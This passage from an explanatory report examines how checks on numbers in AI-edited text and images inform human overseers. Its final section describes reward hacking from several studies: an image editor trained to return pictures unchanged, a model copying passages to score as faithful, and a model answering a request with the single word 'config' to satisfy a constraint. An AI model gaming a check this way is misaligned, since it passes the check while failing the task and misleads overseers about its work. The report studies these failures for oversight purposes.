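Hiding the numbers may even make this mistake more likely. If the numbers are visible, a model might detect an error when the limit for patients with liver disease is higher than for everyone else, whereas [N1] and [N2] look equally plausible in either sentence. Descriptive markers such as [LIMIT_ADULTS] and [LIMIT_LIVER] would help both the model and a human reviewer. A stricter option is to protect the whole phrase, "no more than 2,000 mg if you have liver disease", though this leaves less freedom to restyle it.

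Hiding a number from the model also prevents it from adapting the sentence to that number. It may produce "1 tablets" or call a large dose "small".

#### How often placeholders survive

Some measurements come from privacy software, which replaces names and identity numbers with placeholders before a document goes to an outside model, then restores them in the answer. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had two small models write summaries and reply letters from 190 synthetic British documents, which gave 760 answers. The scoring recorded one placeholder as not restored, but a manual check found that it had been restored correctly. The models altered the form of 65 others, and the software restored them all.

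The models also invented 21 placeholders that had no stored value, which remained visible in the finished text. In Russian, the software restored only about 95% of names correctly, mainly because Russian surnames change their endings depending on their role in the sentence.

The near-perfect English result leaves out two kinds of failure. It counts only placeholders that appear in the answer, so a dropped placeholder doesn't lower the score. It also doesn't test whether each value returned to the right place, so the swapped limits in the leaflet would count as a complete success. Beskorovainyi built both the software and the test, and published the rules for the final test before running it.

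*PromptGraph* (2026) describes a stricter system, which restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the stored table and further checks succeed. It leaves rewritten and invented placeholders unresolved. That seems better for doses, because an obviously missing dose is safer than a wrongly guessed one.

#### Numbers with a verified source

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a related method that lets the model see the values. The model attaches an identifier to each number it writes, and a program compares the number with the stored record before displaying it. The program marks matching numbers as "verified" and leaves any number without an identifier unmarked.

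The tolerance depends on the use. A drug dose might have to match exactly, while a newspaper might accept a nearby figure preceded by "about". The proposed rounding rule is looser than it looks because it rounds both numbers before comparing them. If the policy allows rounding to whole numbers, 6.4% would pass for a recorded 5.7%, since both round to 6.

The program compares the number with its record but not with the sentence around it. It could therefore mark a growth rate for 2024 as matching its record even when the sentence is about 2023.

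### Image masks

For pictures, the strongest protection is to copy everything outside the edited area from the source, as Jiang and colleagues did. A mask M is 1 where the model may edit and 0 elsewhere, and a program combines the two pictures:

output = M × edited picture + (1 − M) × source.

Many tools that accept a mask offer weaker protection. According to *MaskFlow* (2026), existing methods typically give the mask to the model as an additional input. *FlashEdit* (2025) gives an example in which turning an orange cat black can shift the colour and lighting outside the mask. He and colleagues apply a formula much like the one above to the compressed code, which a decoder then turns into the picture. Because the protected area also passes through the decoder, it may not stay identical.

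Jiang and colleagues compared their pixel-copying system with three editors that use feedback from a model to correct themselves, with up to eight calls per edit. Over 160 edits, those editors scored between 0.70 and 0.84 for similarity to the target pictures, and pixel copying scored 0.87. The feedback did not measurably improve on a single edit with a mask. Untouched photographs had scored about as high as pixel copying, so a high score is good evidence that the picture stayed intact, but not that the edit succeeded.

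In 90 cases where a face or printed text was close to the area to be edited, Jiang and colleagues added protection for those details, which raised the share of edits the system declined to make from 13% to 41%.

When the style of the whole picture has to change, a mask can protect only small parts of it. If a floor plan is redrawn in watercolour, a program can copy a printed "3,600 mm" exactly, but the model may redraw the wall beside it at a different length, so that the label no longer matches the wall.

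### What protection hides from an overseer

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance Before Prose*, compared several kinds of protection on the same task. Two models wrote short reports on clinical trials from structured results, rather than restyling existing text. An automatic check flagged numbers that did not match the evidence, and people checked whether each report stated the direction of the result correctly.

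| Method | Number flags per report | Reports with the direction reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 0.27 | 12.0% |
| Instruction to be faithful | 0.25 | 8.9% |
| Check, then rewrite | 0.24 | 10.1% |
| Software prints values the model selects | 0.11 | 14.3% |
| Software fixes each claim before writing | 0.23 | 0% |

Having software print the values gave the fewest number flags but the most reversed results. Reversed results appeared in 17 reports, compared with 14 for unprotected writing, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that protecting the numbers reduced errors in the rest of the report.

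In the last method, a program fixes each claim's numbers, direction and permitted strength, and the model writes only the connecting prose. None of the 116 reports with a clear direction reversed it, partly because the program already had the correct direction. The flags for this method look high because the automatic check is oversensitive. A manual review found no harmful fabrications with this method, compared with about 2.5% when software printed values the model had selected and 5.9% without protection.

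Protection changes what an overseer can learn from the numbers. Suppose that 80% of a model's rewrites are sound apart from their numbers. If nothing protects the numbers, they all survive in 98% of the sound rewrites and 70% of the unsound ones. When every number survives, the chance that the rest is sound is

0.8 × 0.98 / (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.70) ≈ 85%.

When a number is lost, the same calculation gives about 21%, so a lost number is a strong warning. If software copies the numbers, they survive in every rewrite. This makes the leaflet safer but deprives the overseer of that warning, because the chance stays at 80% whatever the model did.

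Readers may draw the opposite conclusion. Solatorio warns that users could take a "verified" mark as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct.

Retries weaken the evidence in a similar way. If a program discards every rewrite that fails, all the delivered documents pass, and the useful information is the number of failed attempts. A program that records this number can ask a person to review a document that needed three attempts.

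Overseers can also record errors before correcting them. The model rewrites the text with the numbers visible, and a program records every mismatch before the program or a person restores the correct values. This keeps the warning and still protects the reader, although correcting a number in free prose is harder than filling a placeholder. Another option is to protect the doses but leave less important figures visible to the model, such as the year a clinic opened. A change to one of those would do little harm but would still be a reason to read the rest of the leaflet closely.

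## What a passed check says about the rest of the output

A stylistic edit that changes a number is defective, and a non-expert can see that. But when every number survives, that is usually only weak evidence that the rest of the text is fine. Among the complaints that Priest had GPT-4o-mini restyle, the rate of material changes was 11.7%, and even a generous calculation suggests it would fall only to about 10.5% among those that passed a check on dollars and years.

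### The case for cheap checks

A hospital manager may be unable to judge whether a plain-language summary of a drug trial is fair, but can see that the summary has 50 mg where the trial report has 5 mg. A medical expert would also count that as an error. A program can make the same comparison on every document at almost no cost, and anyone can confirm the mismatches it lists.

People can also find numerical errors by hand without knowing the subject. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (2015), Cole, Nowbar and colleagues had three scientists look for contradictions in 100 reports of clinical trials, such as subgroups of five, five and six in a trial of 15 patients. The scientists used no specialist knowledge and typically spent 23 minutes on each report.

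These are advantages for scalable oversight, and they justify rejecting an output that fails the check. Accepting an output because it passes requires a further argument that intact numbers make the rest of the output more likely to be intact.

### How much a pass lowers the risk

Call an output defective if it contains a serious error of any kind. The value of a pass then depends on three quantities:

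- the base rate b, the share of all outputs that are defective
- the check recall r, the share of defective outputs that the check flags
- the false-alarm rate a, the share of sound outputs that the check flags

A share b(1 − r) of all outputs are defective but pass, and a share (1 − b)(1 − a) are sound and pass. Dividing the defective passes by all the passes gives

P(defect | pass) = b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − a)].

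The same reasoning for outputs that fail gives

P(defect | fail) = br / [br + (1 − b)a].

Suppose that 10% of outputs are defective and the check flags 2% of the sound ones.

| Check recall | Defective among passes | Defective among failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 74% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 83% |

When a check has a recall of 10%, failing it more than triples the chance that an output is defective, but passing it hardly changes that chance. If defects and false alarms are both rare, a pass lowers the chance of a defect by a proportion roughly equal to the recall, which here is a tenth. If the check never flags a sound output, a failed check proves there is a defect, however low the recall is.

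Recall here is the share of defective outputs that the program flags. A program could find every changed numeral and still have a recall of 10% if nine in ten defective outputs have all their numerals right.

The formula also applies to the narrower question of whether a text is sound apart from its numbers. Only errors outside the numbers then count as defects, and the check flags a defective text only if it also contains a wrong number. If wrong numbers are equally common in texts with and without other errors, r equals a, and a pass gives no information about the rest of the text. The first row of the table shows this case.

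A passed number check is informative about the rest of the output only if number errors and other errors tend to occur together. They might, since a confusing source or a weak model could cause both. But a model could also be very good at copying digits and much worse at preserving how cautious a claim is.

### The complaint rewrites as an example

Priest's audit provides the figures for a rough calculation. Dollar amounts differed in 0.3% of the rewrites and years in 1.0%, so at most 1.3% had a mismatch. Suppose that GPT-5.2, the model judge that flagged material changes in 11.7% of the rewrites, also flagged every one of those mismatches. The check recall is then 1.3 / 11.7, or about 11%, with no false alarms, and

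P(defect | pass) = (11.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 1.3) ≈ 10.5%.

Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.3% of the rewrites. On the same assumptions, recall is 39% and the defect rate among rewrites that pass falls to about 2.0%.

This is an illustration, not a finding of the study. It treats each judge's flags as correct, although the two judges seldom flagged the same rewrites. It also assumes that no rewrite had both a wrong dollar amount and a wrong year, and that every mismatch was material. These last two assumptions make the check look better. If the mismatches were spread evenly over flagged and unflagged rewrites, passing the check would leave the rates at 11.7% and 3.3%.

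The check's value also depends heavily on what counts as a defect. It removes about a tenth of the risk when judged by GPT-5.2's standard and nearly two fifths when judged by Claude Opus 5.5's.

Priest also tried a much stricter screen, which kept only rewrites that neither judge had flagged and whose dollar amounts matched. GPT-4o-mini decided which complaints deserved money. It reached different decisions on two versions of the same complaint 5.0% of the time before screening and 4.7% after. The true reduction could be anywhere from nothing to nearly a fifth. Even so, an edit can apparently keep the facts and still change what the person who complained receives, because the system deciding the case also responds to wording.

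### Errors that leave every number in place

Suppose a customer writes, "The bank may have charged me the $35 fee twice." One rewrite could say the bank did charge it twice, which changes the certainty. Another could say the customer may have paid it twice by mistake, which changes who was responsible. Both keep the $35, so numeral recall and precision are 1. A rewrite can also change the emphasis. For example, if a leaflet opens with a warning that 15% of patients felt sick, a rewrite could move the warning to the last line.

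#### Descriptions that depend on a number

Authors often describe their figures in words, calling a dataset "large-scale" or an accuracy "near-perfect". Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, used GPT-5-mini to look for such descriptions in 199 recent papers that introduced datasets or benchmarks for language technology. It found them in 74 papers (37.2%).

Kruthof then tested whether models update these descriptions when the number changes. In one synthetic paper, the number of documents falls from 215 to 80, so "medium-scale" and "a few hundred items" are no longer true. The table shows how many affected sentences the best editor, a Claude Opus model, revised correctly with and without writing a plan first.

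| What the sentence contains | Example | Direct edit | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number itself | "215 paper-like documents" | 1,239 of 1,239 | 1,232 of 1,239 |
| A standard label | "medium-scale" | 225 of 226 | 222 of 226 |
| A reworded label | "of intermediate scope" | 122 of 168 | 101 of 168 |
| A free description | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 192 of 274 | 141 of 274 |

When the model edited directly, it updated every sentence that stated the number, so a check of those sentences would have found no errors. But it missed about 30% of the harder sentences, or roughly one per paper. Writing a plan first made the descriptions much worse but hardly affected the numbers, so a number check would barely distinguish the two methods.

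Such a check would also be little help in choosing between models. All the models were close to perfect on sentences that stated the number, but the five editors in the main comparison corrected between 15% and 70% of the harder sentences. This is the most direct evidence that getting the numbers right and getting the rest right are separate skills for language models.

The papers were synthetic, and a model judge scored the harder sentences, though it agreed closely with an independent person on a small sample. The edits also changed a fact on purpose, which a stylistic edit should not do. A stylistic edit can still leave a description that doesn't match its number, for example if the model keeps 215 but changes "medium-scale" to "large-scale". If a model has changed 5% to 50% and called it "most patients", a program that restores the 5% leaves the wrong description in place. Kruthof's simple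 find-and-replace program corrected none of the harder sentences.

#### Hedges around a number

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers in several styles. When asked for a cautious tone, the model changed "46.6%" of participants to "approximately 46.6%" and "13%" to "roughly 13%". Every number in the claim stayed the same, but the added words made the claim vaguer and therefore harder to prove wrong.

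Wu and colleagues then asked 11 models that can read images whether a table or figure supported each claim. Every claim came with two versions of the evidence, one supporting it and one contradicting it. After the cautious rewrites, all 11 models labelled contradicted claims as supported more often, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Correcting grammar or improving fluency had little effect.

The final verdicts seldom changed, because most models had given their original ones with near certainty. The shifts persisted when the researchers excluded rewrites that put a hedge before a number or comparison, so those hedges were not the whole cause. When an overseer uses a model to verify claims, an edit can therefore pass a number check and still make a false claim slightly more acceptable to the next check.

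A request to impress reviewers often had the opposite effect. Six of the 11 models became less likely to accept claims that the evidence supported, possibly because the new wording was stronger than the evidence.

Four researchers read 282 of the rewrites and judged that about 82% had kept the original meaning. The share was 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers. The readers often disagreed about which rewrites had changed the meaning, so a checker for meaning would lack the clear standard that a checker for numbers has.

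### When a check can establish correctness

Some checks justify trust in a whole output. In the late 1980s, the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced the program checker, which tests a program's answer to one particular input. It accepts the answers of a correct program and rejects any wrong answer with high probability, whatever caused the error.

Multiplying two large tables of numbers (matrices) gives a simple example. Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B. Redoing the multiplication would be slow, so the checker picks a column v of random zeros and ones and tests whether

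A(Bv) = Cv.

This takes far less work. The two sides always match if C is correct, and they differ at least half the time if even one entry is wrong. An incorrect C therefore has less than a one in a million chance of passing 20 independent tries (0.5²⁰). Recall is almost 1 for every possible error, so a pass is strong evidence that C is correct, even when most of the program's answers are wrong.

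The method works because a matrix product has an exact definition and an error anywhere in C can affect the comparison. A request for "the same leaflet, but friendlier" doesn't define one correct output, and checking the doses won't reveal an error in a warning.

Schedules and other outputs with a complete list of requirements fall in between. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. A reviewer tests one randomly chosen requirement per round and performs the test correctly 90% of the time. If the schedule breaks a single requirement, each round has a 0.9 / 100 = 0.009 chance of exposing it, and the chance of missing it in n rounds is

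(1 − 0.009)ⁿ.

Twenty tests would still have an 83% chance of missing the error. Reducing that to 5% takes 332 tests, which agrees with the paper's figure of more than 300. A program that tested all 100 requirements would be a much better use of effort, if someone could write each requirement down exactly.

A number check covers only some of the requirements on such a list. Running it again or making it more accurate can't extend it to those about certainty or responsibility.

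Proof-like checks are harder still when the work depends on outside answers, such as a person's judgement of whether a leaflet is still clear and fair. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that earlier methods needed extra assumptions, for example an honest opponent in a debate between AI systems. Its own method requires trust in whoever signs the outside answers.

### Do small errors predict larger ones in research papers?

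A number check that can't detect other errors could still help predict them, if careless work tends to contain both numerical errors and other errors. Scientific papers are the best place to look for such a link, because researchers have applied simple numerical checks to many of them.

#### Contradictions in retracted trials

Cole and colleagues found support for the idea in 100 trial reports. Journals had retracted half of them, and the other half came from the same journals. Three readers, who did not know which reports had been retracted, found at least one contradiction in 84% of the retracted reports and 48% of the others.

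If retraction is treated as the defect, these shares are the recall and the false-alarm rate. If 5% of reports deserved retraction, finding no contradictions in a report would lower its chance of deserving retraction to 1.6%, and finding any would raise it to 8.4%. Here a pass is fairly informative and a failure is only a mild warning, the reverse of the complaint example. Because the readers searched for every kind of contradiction, they found some in most of the retracted reports, but also in many reports in good standing.

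Published criticism of these trials rarely mentioned the contradictions, so the contradictions probably did not cause most of the retractions. A single reader would have provided weaker evidence, since 62% of the contradictions were noticed by only one of the three readers.

Trials of stem cells for heart disease show a similar link. *Therapeutic Use of Stem Cells for Myocardial Infarction* reports that Nowbar and colleagues examined 49 trials and found the most discrepancies in those that reported the largest improvements, and few in those that reported no benefit.

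#### GRIM and statcheck

The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. *Tools of the data detective* gives the example of 25 people who rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, with a reported average of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives an average of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so no set of answers can produce 6.98.

In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) found at least one apparently impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology papers they could test. They asked for the data behind 21 papers and received nine sets. All nine confirmed a reporting error, and three of the papers needed extensive corrections. A failure was therefore a reliable sign of some error and quite often of a larger problem. But they would also have needed the data behind papers that passed to learn how reliably a pass indicates that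 a paper is free of errors.

A GRIM pass can also be uninformative. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* explains that the test can't detect anything when the sample has more than 100 people and the average is reported to only two decimals. Number checks on edits have the same weakness when the source contains no numbers.

Statcheck is a program that recalculates p-values, which researchers use to decide whether a result is statistically significant. If a paper reports p = 0.02 but its other figures imply 0.083, the program flags the result. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* puts its sensitivity above 83% and its specificity above 96%. These figures measure how well statcheck detects inconsistent p-values, not how many unsound papers it catches.

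Statcheck also has to find results before it can check them. The largest study of psychology journals described here, *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran it on 30,717 papers. According to *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool*, Statcheck found results to check in 16,695 of them (about 54%) and flagged about half of those. An overseer should therefore record "nothing to check" separately from "passed".

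#### Evidence against a link

A study by Wicherts and colleagues (2011) suggested that inconsistent p-values might be a sign of deeper problems. Seven of the 28 papers whose authors had not shared their data had an error that changed whether a result was significant, compared with none of the 21 whose authors had. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* (Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 286 papers. It found such errors in 8% of papers without shared data and 6% of those with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Withholding data is only an indirect sign of poor work, so small and large errors may still be linked, but this result removes one of the arguments for that link.

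*Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) provides stronger evidence against relying on the text alone. The study covered 209 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. The journal's investigations had found 35 of them so badly compromised that they would have warranted retraction if published. The investigators had individual patient data for all 35, and in 33 they found that this data included false entries, such as repeated patients or impossible values.

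The journal judged a quarter of the 138 trials with patient data to be seriously compromised, but none of the 71 without it. It had not requested data at random, so the true rates may differ. Still, it is more likely that the manuscripts didn't reveal the problems than that all 71 trials were sound. Bramley and colleagues found that the compromised trials had somewhat fewer authors and all came from single centres, but otherwise they could not reliably tell them from the others.

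Discarding work that fails a check doesn't always improve what remains. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies* describes a small meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. Removing the four studies with inconsistencies raised the estimated effect from 0.22 to 0.55, mainly because three of the four had found effects in the opposite direction. In the drug review *Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models*, GRIM flagged seven of 11 studies, and removing them made no material difference. Neither case shows that the remaining studies were more accurate. Texts with more numbers also have more chances to fail, so rejecting every text that fails can leave mostly short or vague ones.

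Numerical errors in papers seem to be a warning sign, but a manuscript without them can still have serious problems. The link between numerical errors and other problems may be weaker for language models. A person who is careless with arithmetic may be careless with other things, but the models in Kruthof's test handled numbers almost perfectly and still left many descriptions wrong.

### Known-answer questions and second opinions

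Companies that pay online workers to label pictures or text often hide questions with known answers among the others. Suppose a worker must answer ten of these correctly to pass. Someone who is right 95% of the time has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing, while someone who is right 70% of the time has a 3% chance. If the two types are equally common, about 95% of the workers who pass are of the more accurate type.

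The inference is strong because the hidden questions resemble the rest of the work and the workers can't identify them. The numbers in a text meet neither condition. They are easier to preserve than shades of certainty, and they are easy to recognise, which matters if developers train models to pass the check.

A check would imitate known-answer questions better if it sampled from all the claims in the source, including who did what and how sure the author was. Someone could list these claims and choose five at random for each rewrite. If a rewrite had changed a tenth of the claims, five accurate comparisons would expose at least one change about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). This takes more work than matching numerals, but a pass is evidence about the whole text.

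A second model can also check for errors beyond numbers, using little compute. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) used one model to detect errors in another's answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, stronger models detected them better. The paper concludes that the right check depends on the kind of mistake a model is likely to make, so its results may not carry over to subtle changes in an edited text.

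In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), one component proposes errors in a solution and another checks whether each is real. Examining smaller pieces of the solution improved results at first, but the gains levelled off. For an edited leaflet, a proposed error might be that "may cause drowsiness" has become "causes drowsiness". A reviewer can check that specific change faster than they can judge whether the whole leaflet is still accurate.

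### A review rule

The difference between a failure and a pass suggests treating them differently.

| Result of the number check | What to do |
|---|---|
| The mismatch is only an equivalent form | Treat the output as a pass |
| The mismatch is real | Reject the output, or correct it and review the whole text |
| The text contains no numbers to check | Treat it as unchecked |
| The output passes, but an error could seriously harm someone | Review the whole text anyway |
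| The output passes and less is at stake | Review a random sample in full |

When a mismatch is real, the reviewer should ask for more evidence instead of only replacing the number. Cole and colleagues similarly propose that journals publish any contradictions readers report and request the patient data from the authors. For an edited text, the equivalent evidence is the source, because a reviewer who reads only the new version can't tell that "may" has become "will".

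The random sample shows how reliable a pass is for a particular model, instruction and type of document. Suppose that 13 of 1,000 rewrites fail the check and all 13 are defective. A reviewer reads 100 of the 987 passes in full and finds serious errors in ten. That suggests about 99 defective passes in total, so the check's recall is roughly 13 / (13 + 99), or 12%. With only ten errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be from 7% to 19%, but even 19% is too low to justify skipping the reviews.

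The reviewers should not know which outputs have passed, since that could make them read less carefully. Mixing in some failed outputs would help hide which ones passed. Outputs in which software has locked the numbers need a separate sample, because they pass the check regardless of what the model did to the rest. A new model or instruction also needs a new sample.

The rarer the error an overseer needs to detect, the larger the sample must be. If 10.5% of the passes are defective, as in the complaint example with GPT-5.2's flags, a sample of 20 has an 89% chance of including at least one defective pass. If only 2% are defective, the chance falls to 33%. If a reviewer reads n passes and finds no defects, the true defect rate is probably below about 3/n, so the reviewer would need to read around 300 passes without finding a defect to be reasonably confident that fewer than 1% are defective.

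## What happens when models are trained to pass the check

A developer who can check an invariant can also train a model to preserve it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the best ones more likely. For the leaflet, the score could be the share of doses that the rewrite left unchanged. This training usually raises the score, but in several recent experiments it also made the outputs worse in ways the score did not measure, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

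### Turning an invariant into a reward

A program that compares numbers is a convenient source of rewards because it can score millions of attempts with little compute, and fluent writing can't raise its scores as it might raise a model judge's. For similar reasons, Lassoued and colleagues suggest that developers could train image editors on ABACUS, their object-counting check.

Such checks still make mistakes. ABACUS agreed with people on 92% of 480 edits they had confirmed to have the right count, so training would sometimes penalize a correct edit. A reward for matching numerals character by character would also penalize a model for writing 37% instead of 0.37, and the model would learn to avoid equivalent forms.

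Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChartEditor*, used rewards of this kind to train a chart editor. The model looks at a picture of a chart and writes code for an edited version. The team started with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and first trained it on about 160,000 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning on 6,000 more, with eight attempts per training step. Fixed rules gave each attempt three scores:

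- Format is 1 if a program can find the reasoning and the code in the answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Execution is 1 if the code runs without an error within 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise.
- Rendering measures how closely the bars, points and other objects match those in the correct edited chart.

For rendering, a program pairs the objects one to one. If the model drew M objects of some type and the correct chart has N, then

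score = total similarity of the pairs / max(M, N),

so both missing and surplus objects lower it. The full reward is format + execution × rendering.

The table shows what each part added on the team's own benchmark. The average also covers colours and chart type.

| Reward | Code that runs | Text | Layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 66.3% | 47.6 | 43.3 | 50.8 |
| Format and execution | 73.8% | 46.5 | 47.0 | 54.6 |
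| All three | 76.8% | 52.9 | 48.7 | 58.1 |

The original model scored 9.5, and reinforcement learning without the worked examples raised its score only to 18.5. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the examples. The execution and rendering rewards added 7.3 points.

On the team's own benchmark, the trained model easily beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model 24 times its size, which averaged 29.8. But on ChartEdit, another team's benchmark, the larger model's charts scored 71.0 and the trained model's 55.3. The team's own benchmark probably overstates the trained model's ability, because it uses the same kind of charts as the training data and a layout measure that resembles the reward. Training still raised the model's ChartEdit score from 24.3 to 55.3.

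The rendering reward requires a correct version of every chart, whereas a reward based on an invariant needs only the source.

### The model that changes nothing

An editor that returns its input unchanged nearly matches the best real editor on a plain average of the three ABACUS scores, but scores zero when they are multiplied. The choice of formula matters even more in training, because a model rewarded on the average can learn to make no edits.

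Suppose a developer scores each new leaflet from 0 to 1 for friendliness and for the share of doses kept.

| Output | Friendliness | Doses kept | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged leaflet | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Clumsy rewrite | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Good rewrite | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The good rewrite scores highest under both formulas, but a model learns only from the attempts it makes. If its early rewrites are mostly clumsy, returning the leaflet unchanged scores higher under the average, and the model may settle on that before it learns to write well. Under the product, even a clumsy rewrite scores higher than the unchanged leaflet.

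Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Critic*, saw this happen when they trained the image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. A reward model scored how well each edit followed the instruction (E) and preserved the rest of the picture (P). The table gives the results out of 10 on a separate benchmark, GEdit-Bench.

| Reward | Following the instruction | Picture quality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
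| None (before training) | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 |
| 0.5E + 0.5P | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 |
| 0.6E + 0.4P | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 |
| E × (0.6 + 0.4P) | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 |

When the parts of the reward were weighted equally, the editor learned to return pictures almost identical to the originals. Picture quality rose, presumably because an untouched photograph has no editing flaws. The reward model was a learned judge, but an exact program would have caused the same problem, because it would correctly give an unchanged picture full marks for preservation.

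The last formula solved the problem, but it still gives 0.6 to an edit that carries out the instruction and ruins everything else. For a leaflet, a developer might prefer to give no reward if any dose is wrong. But a model whose early attempts all score 0 has nothing to learn from. Chen and colleagues had a similar difficulty. Their model rarely wrote working code at first, so they began its training with simpler charts.

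Language models can also learn to pass a check by copying. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages, with a reward for staying faithful to them. The reward rose to 98.9 as the model copied more sentences from the passages, but its answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and its score for correct answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6. With a penalty for straying too far from the original model, that score was 41.8 instead of 27.6, but the answers contained more empty sentences.

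*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* uses a recall score to accept or reject edits. If that score were used as a training reward, a model could get the maximum score by copying the source unchanged or by listing only its names, numbers and keywords.

### Quality that the reward leaves out

Scoring the edit itself stops a model from returning the input unchanged, but the model can still do badly on whatever the scores don't cover. The best evidence for this comes from training on checkable instructions, such as writing a set number of sentences or using a word three times.

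Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained an 8-billion-parameter version of the open model Tülu 3 in this way. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark with the same types of instruction as the training data, rose from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to general requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its mathematics and general knowledge scores fell by only one or two points. One trained model responded to an arithmetic problem about a flower shop by repeating the required keywords over and over.

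Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the effect more directly. They trained small open models in five settings on about 95,000 requests, each with one to five checkable constraints. They tested the models on IFBench, whose constraints did not appear in training. A program checked the constraints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request.

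| Average over five settings | Before training | Trained on the check alone | Trained with CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints satisfied (%) | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
| Quality of the answer | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Change in quality where the answer passed before and after | – | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| Change in quality where the answer failed before and passed after | – | −2.05 | −0.28 |

In one example, the request was to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times. The model trained only on the check answered with the single word "config", which passed.

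GPT-5.6 Sol judged the answers against the request alone, so some loss of quality comes from obeying an awkward constraint. But this can't easily explain the 1.26-point drop on requests where the model already met the constraint before training.

CALIF, the method in the last column, is Yoon and colleagues' remedy. It uses the original model to calculate how likely each response would be if the request had no constraints. A passing response earns a bonus if this likelihood falls between those of two responses by the original model, one written with the constraints and one without. A response above this range earns nothing, because repetitive text is also very likely. When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded likelihood in their smallest model, its answers grew from 485 tokens to 1,677 and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

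These experiments may exaggerate the risk for stylistic edits. A constraint such as "use no word more than five times" often conflicts with giving a good answer, whereas a good restyling would keep numbers such as doses unchanged anyway. None of these studies trained a model to preserve the numbers in restyled text and then evaluated the rest of the text.

#### When quality held up or rose

Training on checks doesn't always make answers worse in other ways. Yoon and colleagues also tested models on three benchmarks with broader criteria, such as whether an answer was useful and factual. Models trained on the check alone improved on 14 of 45 comparisons, and those trained with CALIF improved on 40. Trained on the check alone, Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode met every criterion on 44.6% of the requests in one benchmark, up from 41.1%.

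Adding a broader judgement to the reward seems to help. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) combined exact checks with a model judge to decide whether each response did what the user wanted. Qwen2.5-32B's score rose from 79.5 to 87.4 on instructions of the same type as the training data, and from 62.6 to 66.8 on FollowBench, which has more open-ended instructions. Its average over 12 tests of general ability stayed at 75.3. Pyatkin and colleagues added a model of human preferences to their reward and got an AlpacaEval score of 31.6, close to the original 33.5, but lost most of the improvement on IFBench.

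In *VerIF* (2025), removing the model judge from the reward and training on exact checks alone lowered the score on the broader benchmark CFBench from 72.0 to 59.0. It also lowered the score on IFEval from 84.5 to 74.7, even though programs can check every instruction in that benchmark. But using a model judge brings back the risk that the trained model learns to produce answers the judge wrongly accepts, so a developer has to weigh that risk against the lower scores from exact checks alone.

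#### A model of divided effort

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) explains the neglect with a model from economics, in which an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality but is rewarded for only some of them. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into the unrewarded aspects than it would under the best division, and usually puts in less.

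Suppose that numbers and tone matter equally and that quality in each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split of effort is then 50:50. If a reward for numbers alone drives half of the agent's behaviour, the agent may give tone half as much weight as numbers. The effort spent on each is proportional to the square of its weight, so the split becomes 80:20.

The proof compares the agent with an ideal use of the same effort, not with the same model before training. If training also makes the model more capable, tone can improve even as its share of the effort shrinks. For example, 20% of triple the effort is more than 50% of the original effort. The theory is therefore consistent with the cases where unscored quality rose, but it doesn't predict how common they will be.

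### Why a pass means less after training

When number errors tend to occur alongside other errors, passing the number check is some evidence that the rest of the text is correct too. Training a model to pass the check can weaken that evidence, because it can remove the number errors and leave the others.

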